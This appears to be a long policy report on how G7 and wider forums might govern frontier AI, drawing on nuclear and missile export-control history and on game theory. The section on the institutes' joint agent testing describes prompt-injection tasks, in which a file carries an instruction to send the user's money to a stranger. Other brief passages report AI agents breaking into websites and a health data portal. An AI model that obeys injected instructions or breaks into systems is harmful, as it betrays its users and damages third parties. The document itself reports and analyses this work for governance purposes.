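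The central threshold is the ability of a missile to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose the weight because a country's first nuclear weapon is likely to be crude and heavy, and the range because it matches the distances in most of the regions where they thought a nuclear missile might be used. An engineer can calculate a missile's payload and range from its design, although the same missile will fly further with a lighter load.

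The regime sorts exports into categories, as the MTCR website explains:

| Export | Rule |
|---|---|
| Factories for missiles above the threshold | Never allowed |
| Complete missiles, large drones and space rockets above the threshold, and major parts such as engines | Allowed only on rare occasions |
| Less sensitive parts and dual-use goods | Allowed case by case, with a licence |

Each member government issues its own licences, and the regime has no inspectors. Members discuss disagreements about sales among themselves. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a member considering a sale that another has refused must first consult the member that refused it. Membership gives no right to buy missile technology from other members.

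The group grew from seven founders to 25 members by the end of 1993 and has 35 today. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. Some early members had little missile technology of their own. Ireland and New Zealand, for example, wanted to avoid becoming transit points for other countries' goods.

China has never joined the regime. In February 1992 it promised the United States in writing to follow the rules, but it refused to accept changes the members made in January 1993, which extended the regime to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. Some members therefore did not regard China as following the regime at all. China had no part in drafting the changes, so it could say that it had kept its original promise.

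### Whether the missile controls worked

Several missile programmes ended or slowed after the Missile Technology Control Regime was set up in 1987. Ozga credits the regime with helping to end Argentina's Condor II project and two Brazilian missile systems, and with delaying India's programme and Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *missile technology control regime mtcr guidelines released* also reports that the regime slowed or stopped several programmes, but that India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan continued theirs.

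In the regime's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 export licences and the other members refused 13, according to US General Accounting Office figures that Ozga cites. These figures don't show how many buyers found another supplier, or how many never applied because they expected a refusal.

Brazil's air force provided more direct evidence in March 1988, when it said it could not build a planned space rocket before 1992 because of the restrictions on parts. The air force was in a good position to know what it lacked, but it also had a reason to blame foreigners for the delay.

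It is harder to show that the regime caused these results. The United States was also pressing Argentina and Brazil directly, and missile programmes also fail because of cost, technical trouble or a change of government. A convincing study would need to show what would have happened to Condor II without the regime. Ozga concludes that the controls can delay a determined country but can't stop it unless other pressures are at work. This seems about right, given how many programmes survived.

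Members also broke or stretched the rules. In autumn 1987, a few months after the announcement, American and British officials accused the Italian company SNIA-BPD of supplying technology for Condor II. The United States stopped selling the company American technology until Italy dealt with the matter, and Italian authorities later charged nine former employees. Enforcement worked in this case, but it came from a government that controlled supplies the company needed.

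American pressure was less effective against France. In 1989 France planned to transfer rocket engine technology to Brazil and argued that the rules allowed it because the purpose was peaceful. The regime does permit cooperation on space programmes, even though space launchers and ballistic missiles use nearly identical technology. France seemed to drop the deal after American protests but reconsidered when China approached Brazil, and President François Mitterrand then approved it.

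China's approach to Brazil illustrates a general problem. When a seller outside the group is ready to make a sale, a member that refuses loses business and may prevent nothing. In July 2020 the US government itself loosened its interpretation of the rules to export more large drones. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the decision by arguing that less scrupulous suppliers outside the regime were filling the market anyway. The argument has some force, but any exporter that wants to sell more can make it.

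### The three cases compared

| | Baruch Plan | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the technology | The United States alone had the bomb | The founders included most major exporters and the Soviet Union | The G7 countries were major suppliers, but so were the Soviet Union and China |
| Who wrote the rules | The United States | The United States wrote the first draft and weakened it for France | The G7 countries, closely following American rules |
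| Who could observe compliance | The Authority, through ownership and inspection | IAEA inspectors for the exported goods; nobody for the members' licensing | No inspectors; members relied on intelligence and on one another |
| How outsiders responded | The Soviet Union abstained and built its own bomb | They complained of a cartel; many later joined | Many joined; China followed some of the rules; others kept building missiles |

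The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime lasted partly because they required less of their members. A French official predicted in 1975 that the suppliers would agree only on the least common denominator, and the American negotiator replied that this was in the nature of such talks. But a weak agreement can become stronger later. The nuclear suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The missile regime extended its controls to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons, and later added a rule for goods not on its list.

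American leadership helped most at the start, when someone had to draft a text and persuade the others. It caused more trouble later, when the United States enforced the missile rules against an Italian firm but reinterpreted them for its own drones, and pushed through the exception for India. Members with less influence could not have reinterpreted the rules or secured the exception.

### What carries over to AI models

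Nuclear and missile controls depend on objects that are hard to make and easy to count, such as centrifuges and rocket engines. For frontier AI, the best equivalent is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. Amodei's reported proposal for a chip trade that excludes China therefore resembles the supplier groups. Before the Nuclear Suppliers Group adds a dual-use item to its list, members ask whether they can control it and whether anyone developing weapons has tried to buy it. Advanced chips would pass both tests, although most buyers want them for ordinary business.

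Model weights are much easier to copy than rocket engines. A country that buys one engine still needs a factory to make a second, which is why the missile regime is strictest about factories. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and train the copy further, so handing over the weights is more like exporting the engine and the factory together. An export control on weights would therefore have to take effect before the developer publishes them or a thief copies them.

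A government can't take back a missile it has sold, but a company that keeps its model on its own computers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, can close a customer's account the same day. The conditions of a licence are therefore much easier to enforce, though the supplier's government also gains the power over its allies that Washington used in June 2026.

Governments could also borrow the missile regime's rule that a member consults another before supplying a customer the other has refused. If the United States refused a customer access to a model that can find security flaws, France would have to consult Washington before letting Mistral supply a similar one. The rule would not require inspectors or a common licensing office, but governments would have to license access to models or at least know whom their companies serve, and few do either.

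Thresholds carry over to AI less well. A missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres in 1987 can do the same today. The EU's computing threshold becomes outdated faster, because developers find ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing and can improve a finished model with better tools. An AI threshold would need frequent revision, but the missile regime, which decides by consensus, took more than five years to extend its rules to chemical and biological weapons.

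It is also hard to tell whether a country is complying. Under the Baruch Plan, a dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would have been clear evidence of a violation, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model can look the same from outside as one that runs an online shop. Inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, and companies would fear for their trade secrets.

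Penalties on companies can also discourage governments from sharing information. In 1989, when Congress was considering sanctions on firms that broke the missile rules, Senator Richard Lugar asked whether allies would still tell Washington about their own companies if doing so could lead to American penalties. The signatories of the Paris call will face the same problem with AI incidents. A developer or its government may stay silent if an honest report could lead to a ban, so the signatories may need to treat those who report promptly more leniently than those who conceal incidents.

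The biggest difference is whom the rules restrain. The nuclear suppliers and the missile regime mainly kept technology from others, whereas France and Canada want to examine models that G7 members' own companies build. Their proposals are closer to the Baruch Plan, under which the leading country would have accepted limits on itself. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure of that plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it is in humanity's interest. Signore Galilei concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Both readings fit the history, but a country gives up far less by accepting a test before release than by surrendering the world's only nuclear arsenal. The plan's failure is therefore a strong argument against a world authority that owns every frontier model, but it offers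 little evidence about shared testing.

Political will may be harder to find for AI. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were a warning, but on a much smaller scale.

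The history also helps in deciding whom to invite. Kissinger brought the Soviet Union into the nuclear group at the beginning, which left no major exporter outside it to undercut the seven founders. The G7 excluded the Soviet Union and China from the missile talks, and China was soon competing for the Brazilian contract that France had nearly abandoned. A G7 agreement on access to frontier AI would likewise not cover Chinese models unless China accepted similar limits.

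## Wider forums: the UN, the AI summits, the institutes' network and US-China talks

Most of the world's governments, including China's, would have no part in writing a G7 agreement on frontier AI. Several other forums include more of them, but those China belongs to have so far produced mostly declarations and plans to talk. The best technical work comes from a network of ten government testing bodies, and China is not a member.

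| Forum | Who takes part | Task | Main output by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Dozens of governments, plus companies | Agree on priorities | Four summit declarations; safety pledges by companies |
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Improve test methods | Three joint tests and a guide to good practice |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess published research | A preliminary report |
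| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss how to govern AI | A first meeting |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Discuss risks; warn each other of incidents | An agreement to set up a channel |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Coordinate economic policy | Non-binding principles |

### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They could agree partly because the declaration required no tests and set no limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help to test new models.

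At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to link their safety institutes. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The Hiroshima code contains no such promise. But the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own level, so a reckless company could set a high one and still comply.

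The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to jobs, energy use and wider access to AI. About 60 governments and organisations, including China and India, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little in it about national security and too little practical clarity on global governance. A stronger passage on security might have won over Britain, but it would not have addressed Vance's objection to regulation.

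India's summit in February 2026 drew the most support. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, backed its declaration, which promoted voluntary projects for sharing AI tools and expertise. The United States signed even though Kratsios, who led its delegation, said in Delhi that his government rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatories has roughly tripled since Bletchley, while the declarations now contain less about the dangers of the most capable models.

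### The network of testing institutes

The institutes' network that leaders had promised in Seoul began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the network in 2026.)

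The institutes' network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a new mandate and its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, because a group that measures models sounds less like a future regulator than one that makes them safe.

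The network's third joint test, in 2025, covered AI agents. Nine of the ten members took part, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the half on cyberattacks.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks in Singapore's half. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to open contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A few innocent requests were easy to mishandle, such as posting several tweets from a file when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

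Most of the test's roughly 1,500 tasks were translations of the same 158 tasks, which the institutes presented in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

The agents passed only about 40% of the English tasks. The better of the two models reached about 57% in its best language, and the other about 35%. An earlier joint test used conversations instead of tasks, and its best results were about 99%.

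In these tests, an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, so a government could not use it alone to decide whether a model was fit for release.

The institutes also tried using two AI models as judges, because humans can't read thousands of transcripts quickly. The verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for the other, and in most languages they were too lenient.

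For the cyber half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models through sets of hacking exercises, varying one setting at a time. Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. In 13–40% of failed tasks, the models had run into faults in the testers' virtual machines, so the results may understate the models' abilities. Two governments could therefore run the same exercises and reach different verdicts because one had a buggy test environment.

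This is useful preparation for a shared standard, and more concrete than the G7's promise to discuss comparability. However, the institutes treated the exercise mainly as research into methods and withheld the models' names. The exercise did not show that ten governments could jointly test an unreleased frontier model when its developer is worried about secrets and the launch date is near.

The members also had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three published joint tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but the records don't show it running a model. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could best spot the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring.

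Money doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Canada, a rich country, translated tasks and analysed results, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in any of the three tests. Canada may have chosen that role, but it would still need more experience of running tests, or partners with that experience, before it could host a board that runs its own model evaluations.

By the end of 2025, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had agreed that evaluators should state in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and explain how uncertain the results are. They had not settled how much to publish when a test method might help someone misuse a model. In July 2026 they issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which includes instructions for running an evaluation,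 tracking the results and fixing errors in the test itself.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members assess existing research and report every year, much as Canada and France had wanted their own panel to do in 2018. The UN panel doesn't test models itself.

The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Two members are American and two are Chinese (AP, 2026). In a preliminary report published about a week before governments met in Geneva in July, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with the growth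 of AI's capabilities, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 people took part, with representatives from 170 countries, and that the next session will be in New York in 2027. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computers and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. A G7 coalition that offered only tests of frontier models would therefore not provide what many governments want most.

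The US representative called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Her government wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic competition. But neither body can regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a precaution against what might follow, as with the Global Partnership on AI. The objection is also fairly recent, since in March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

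America's allies don't support every UN initiative on AI either. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI in development. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before its substantive talks had begun. Canada and Japan also opposed the draft, though Canada said its objections were mainly about procedure. The allies had supported the panel in February, so their votes in November don't mean that they oppose all UN work on AI.

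### China's proposals

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Developing countries have reason to take the warning seriously, since the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and showed in June 2026 that it could cut off every foreigner's access to a model.

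China has also continued to support the UN. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's Xiong'an Vision, released in October 2026, calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Chinese developers already publish powerful models that anyone can download, so the offer of open technology is credible. The offer also serves China's interests, because countries that build their public services on Chinese models may depend on Chinese engineers and updates.

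Chinese state media treat American safety rules as part of the rivalry. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that in early September an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. The June order gives the accusation some support. But a world organisation for cooperation would not necessarily let outsiders examine Chinese models either, and a safety standard would require that access in China as much as in the United States.

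### The US-China dialogue

While the United States was resisting the UN's work, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Non-state actors were a sensible place to start, because neither government wants a criminal gang to have a tool like Mythos.

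After a second summit, in Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. Otherwise the two governments' texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

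The White House gave no starting date for the channel. Κουνέλη points out that the White House also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several specialists on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify the other side. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

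Triolo's first condition is the hardest to meet soon. American arrangements for frontier models are mostly voluntary, so the US government may not hear about an incident from the company in time to warn China, even with a hotline. OpenAI itself took days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each side fears helping the other. He still thought talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

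Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round was due by November. There is no clear public evidence that it took place. The agreement to talk therefore matters mainly as a change in attitude. The two governments had said little to each other about AI since 2024, and they now accept that an accident could concern them both.

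### The G20 under American and British chairs

The United States has also found the G20 useful now that it holds the presidency. It skipped the November 2025 Johannesburg summit, where the other leaders called for "human-centered" and "development-oriented" AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* warned that others would take a larger role if the United States pulled back.

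Ten months later, on 2 September 2026, ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed an American text, the Carolina Principles, with China and Russia among the supporters. The principles encourage governments to make rules for each sector, work closely with companies when vetting new technology, and consider what is lost when useful products are delayed. They also advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The principles are not binding. The leaders are due to consider them in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

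Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all the G20 nations had endorsed the framework. But his government had excluded South Africa, a G20 member, from all of that year's meetings, as Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20* reports. South Africa is also missing from the list of signatories in El Universal's *EU propone al G20 marco para impulsar la IA*, though that list is incomplete.

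The ministers' declaration supports rules based on risk "when appropriate", which lets the EU keep its AI Act, and it protects national sovereignty over technology policy. One of its six parts concerns AI standards, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). At the meeting, Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination. Altman and Hassabis also raised the need for international standards and oversight.

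Canada, France and Britain supported this text shortly before they began promoting new arrangements for AI. They can argue that a testing board or an information-sharing group is not a regulator. But Washington can cite the principles against them, especially against Canada, whose minister has described his proposed board's work as a kind of global regulation.

Burnham will inherit the Carolina Principles when Britain takes over the presidency. His government has presented cooperation on AI risks alongside the technology's benefits, including better treatment for cancer and dementia, according to Libnanews. This may help him with countries that have no frontier developer, since a Manchester compact would give them more than rules for other countries' companies. The principles show that the United States, China and Russia can agree on AI, but only on a text that requires little of them, whereas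 Burnham wants international standards.

### Comparing the forums

| Forum | Speed | Technical skill | China included? | Countries without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A declaration every 6–12 months | Low in the declarations | Yes | Dozens |
| Institutes' network | Months for a joint test | High | No | A few, such as Kenya |
| UN panel and Dialogue | One report and one meeting a year | High on research; no testing | Yes | All can join the Dialogue |
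| US-China dialogue | Possibly hours for a warning, once the channel works | Unknown | Yes | None |
| G20 | One summit a year | Low, apart from specialist bodies it consults | Yes | Several |

The American government makes the bluntest case for a small group. Its representative Lauren Lovelace told the General Assembly in February that the Trump administration would support "like-minded nations working together" on AI, but would not give authority to international bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence in order to build surveillance societies. Sharing tests widely does pose a security problem. A test of whether a model can break into a power station is also a guide to breaking into one, and a developer is unlikely to give it to an institution with 193 member governments.

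Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, also supported acting in smaller groups. She said in Geneva that governments need not wait for a structure "that all 193 member states agree", and argued that coalitions from several regions had moved first on climate change and human rights and could do the same on AI. Her remarks were mainly about protecting children. Baerbock wanted coalitions to prepare the way for a global framework, whereas Lovelace wanted them to replace one.

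Advocates of a wide forum first argue that it is fairer. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said AI is too consequential for a few to shape. The UN argues that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, but no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was the G7's own.

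They also have a practical argument. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI creates an interdependence that no state can govern by itself. For example, VOA reports that in 2026 Australia, which is outside the G7, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A G7 incident group would have had no Australian member to warn or learn from.

The Spanish argument is most convincing for incidents, because an agent can break into computers anywhere and a warning need not reveal how a model works. It is less convincing for tests before release, which require specialists and a developer's trust. But a small testing group could publish its main findings and let other countries propose tasks, as Kenya did. If the group kept everything to itself, governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's would have to choose between American and Chinese assurances without being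 able to check either.

A wide forum also needs money to work as intended. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that the Dialogue gives "every country a seat at the table". But Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

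## Should one country lead?

No G7 government has everything it needs to lead on frontier AI standards. The United States can compel most frontier developers, but it has given its allies reasons to distrust how it uses that power. The EU has a binding law but few leading developers. Britain has skilled testers but no AI law, and Japan, Canada and France are mainly good at bringing governments together. How much a leader can achieve also depends on what the governments are trying to agree on. A country can often settle which reporting form everyone uses by adopting one first. But it can't get its rivals to test their models by testing its own first, because they may skip testing to release sooner.

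### The standards game

Political scientists often describe such problems as games, in which each player's result depends on both players' choices. Suppose governments A and B each have a form on which developers report a model's dangerous abilities. The table shows both governments' scores for each combination of choices, with A's score first.

| | B uses A's form | B uses B's form |
|---|---|---|
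| **A uses A's form** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's form** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each government prefers its own form because its officials and companies already know it. But sharing either form is better than using two, since developers then write one set of answers and both governments can compare them. Once both use A's form, the agreement needs no enforcement, because B would drop from 2 points to 0 if it went back to its own.

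The difficulty is choosing which form to use. If the governments can't coordinate, each has to guess what the other will pick. In the mixed equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its odds, each sticks with its own form 60% of the time. They then match only 48% of the time and average 1.2 points each.

With a leader, the governments don't have to guess what each other will do. If A announces that it will use its own form whatever happens, B's best response is to adopt it. B then gets 2 points, more than the 1.2 it can expect without a leader, so even the follower gains. But the leader gets 3, so both governments want to lead.

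*Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) calls this a dilemma of common aversions. The governments disagree about which outcome is best but agree on one they want to avoid. Conventions can solve it, and they are self-enforcing because a country that breaks one immediately hurts itself. For example, a pilot who ignores air traffic rules endangers his own plane.

Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) focuses more on which country gets the extra point. Krasner agreed that states need institutions to solve coordination problems. But neither government can improve on (3, 2) or (2, 3) without the other losing, and he found that national power usually decided between such outcomes. His evidence came from disputes over communications. States created common rules for the radio spectrum, where no country could settle the matter alone. They created none for international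 broadcasting or satellite observation of other countries, where power was unequal and states disagreed about basic principles.

This pattern fits frontier AI fairly well. Washington can decide alone who may use Mythos, so it has little need to negotiate about access. But it needs other countries' cooperation to set how testers in Tokyo or London record their results, so agreement on a common test format is more likely.

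### The testing game

Now suppose A and B each have a frontier developer. Each government decides whether to make its developer test a new model thoroughly, and fix any problems the tests find, before releasing it.

| | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not test** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 points by testing and 4 by skipping the tests, because its developer reaches customers first. If B doesn't test, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is worth an extra point either way. In this prisoners' dilemma, both governments therefore skip and get 2 points each, although both would get 3 if they both tested.

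Setting a good example doesn't help. If A tests first and B can see that it has, B still prefers 4 points to 3, and A is left with 1.

A penalty of more than one point for skipping the tests would make testing a government's better choice, whatever the other government does. A reward of the same size for testing would work equally well, which is the logic of Altman's July proposal to give access to countries that follow the rules. But how well a penalty deters depends on how likely inspectors are to catch a skipped test. If they catch one in four, the penalty has to be more than four points.

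Repetition can also help. If each government promises to keep testing for as long as the other does, one that cheats gets 4 points once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. Cheating then leaves it worse off overall if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before.

Stein doubted that the prospect of future dealings would often save cooperation between states. He thought the stakes were usually so high that states would cheat for fear of being exploited, unless they had a formal agreement with monitoring and enforcement. AI gives his doubts some support, because a government that expects one release to bring its developer a lasting lead will care little about future dealings.

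In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) warned against treating every failure to cooperate as a prisoners' dilemma. He showed that coordination problems and prisoners' dilemmas call for different institutions and give a dominant country different roles. In the standards game, which is a coordination problem, a leader needs to be visible and stick to its choice. In the testing game, which is a prisoners' dilemma, it also needs some way to punish or reward the other countries, and they need a way to check on it.

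Real governments don't fit either game exactly. American developers have voluntarily given models to CAISI, the US government's testing centre, so testing must bring them some benefit or be less of a burden than it is in the table. Most governments also have no frontier developer, so they have no choice to make in the testing game, but their hospitals and banks still face the risks if the others skip the tests.

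### Which problem is which

| Part of AI governance | Closest game | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format of risk reports | Standards | Any shared format beats several |
| Definition of an incident | Standards | Warnings are useful only if others understand them |
| Test methods | Mostly standards | Shared methods help everyone, but a lenient one may favour somebody's developer |
| Reporting one's own incidents | Testing | An honest company looks worse than a silent rival |
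| Holding back a model until it passes | Testing | A rival can release first |
| Refusing to sell chips or access | Testing | Another supplier can take the customer |

The Paris call promises a standard format for comparing models' risks. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that this would cut through companies' cryptic warnings about their own products. A shared format could survive without penalties. In the same article, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, says that a declaration without teeth or people to follow it up "will never work". He is probably right about the call's promises to test models and report incidents, because a company can gain by doing less than its rivals.

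Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that in most agreements, states first have to choose among several possible deals and then enforce the one they chose. He also found that governments that expect to deal with one another for a long time have more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with the deal for longer.

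This suggests making the duty to test frontier AI permanent but reviewing the tests themselves every year or two. A permanent duty would give governments a reason to keep cooperating, because they would have future benefits to protect. With regular reviews, a government that loses the argument over the first version of the tests wouldn't be stuck with it for decades, and the tests would need frequent revision anyway.

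### What the United States would bring

The testing game requires a leader that can punish and reward, and the United States can do more of both than any other G7 government. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, and Anthropic's response to the June order showed how quickly they can act under pressure. The growth of the missile regime also suggests that other countries will join a group built on American rules.

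A country where the developers are based is essential to any agreement, but it doesn't follow that it should run the agreement. The Financial Stability Board, for example, has had a Canadian and a British chair, although the United States carries more weight in world finance than Canada or Britain.

The United States also has a strong position in chips, but it depends on other countries. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. A chip trade that excludes China, as Amodei reportedly proposed, would need the cooperation of several allies, who could ask for a say in testing or a promise of access in return.

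American officials see many models before other governments do, which should help them write good tests. But early access makes the United States a better leader only if it shares what it learns, and its planned cyber test is classified.

Enforcement is the strongest part of the American claim to lead. Washington can punish an American company that skips a test and withhold models from a country that breaks the rules. But no other member can do much if Washington decides that an American model should come out first. In the testing game, a leader with this power could make B test, skip the tests itself, and leave B with 1 point. The United States did something milder when it applied the missile rules more strictly to others than to itself.

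### Reasons to distrust an American leader

If the United States led, its government would be regulating products that it also helps to export. Scott describes a policy of exporting an "American AI technology stack" of hardware and software, often with public financing through the Commerce Department. That department also tests frontier models and decides on export licences, so an official who finds a serious flaw in a model may be holding up a product that colleagues are promoting abroad. Li (2026) similarly observes in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests increasingly shape the rules that developers call global.

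A defender of American leadership can answer that the alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Canada is investing C$1.6 billion in Cohere, and France hopes that Mistral will succeed. This is a fair objection to Canadian or French leadership, but it supports outside testing more than it supports American leadership, because if every government with a domestic AI developer has a conflict of interest, none should have the final word on its own companies' models.

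The United States has also reversed its policy often, for example on the Global Partnership on AI, the UN's work on AI and compulsory licences. Elections change policy in every democracy, and one of these reversals brought the United States into an international group. But American reversals affect other countries more. If a new British government loses interest in AI, its allies need another host for their meetings, but if American policy changes, they may lose access to the models. A law passed by Congress would reassure them more than an executive order, because a president couldn't repeal it alone.

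Allies worry most directly about Washington's power to cut off access. After the June order, Carney said that countries needed to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", as Chan reports. Supporters of a US-led coalition could say that it would make this arbitrary power predictable, and it might if Washington bound itself to published conditions. Without that commitment, joining would give allies little protection and might discourage them from developing alternatives.

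American leadership is also hard for other countries to accept. Many countries in the global south have always seen the United States as a bully, according to the Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. Countries accepted the missile regime anyway, but its members shared the aim of keeping missiles from other countries. A frontier AI coalition would ask its members to accept Washington's judgement about American products that their own citizens use.

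The United States can't be left out, because it has the strongest enforcement powers. But these objections suggest that it shouldn't also write the tests and judge the results.

### The EU's law and its market

The EU is the only other G7 participant with comparable power over American developers. Under its AI Act, companies with general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. These powers provide the penalty that an ordinary declaration lacks in the testing game.

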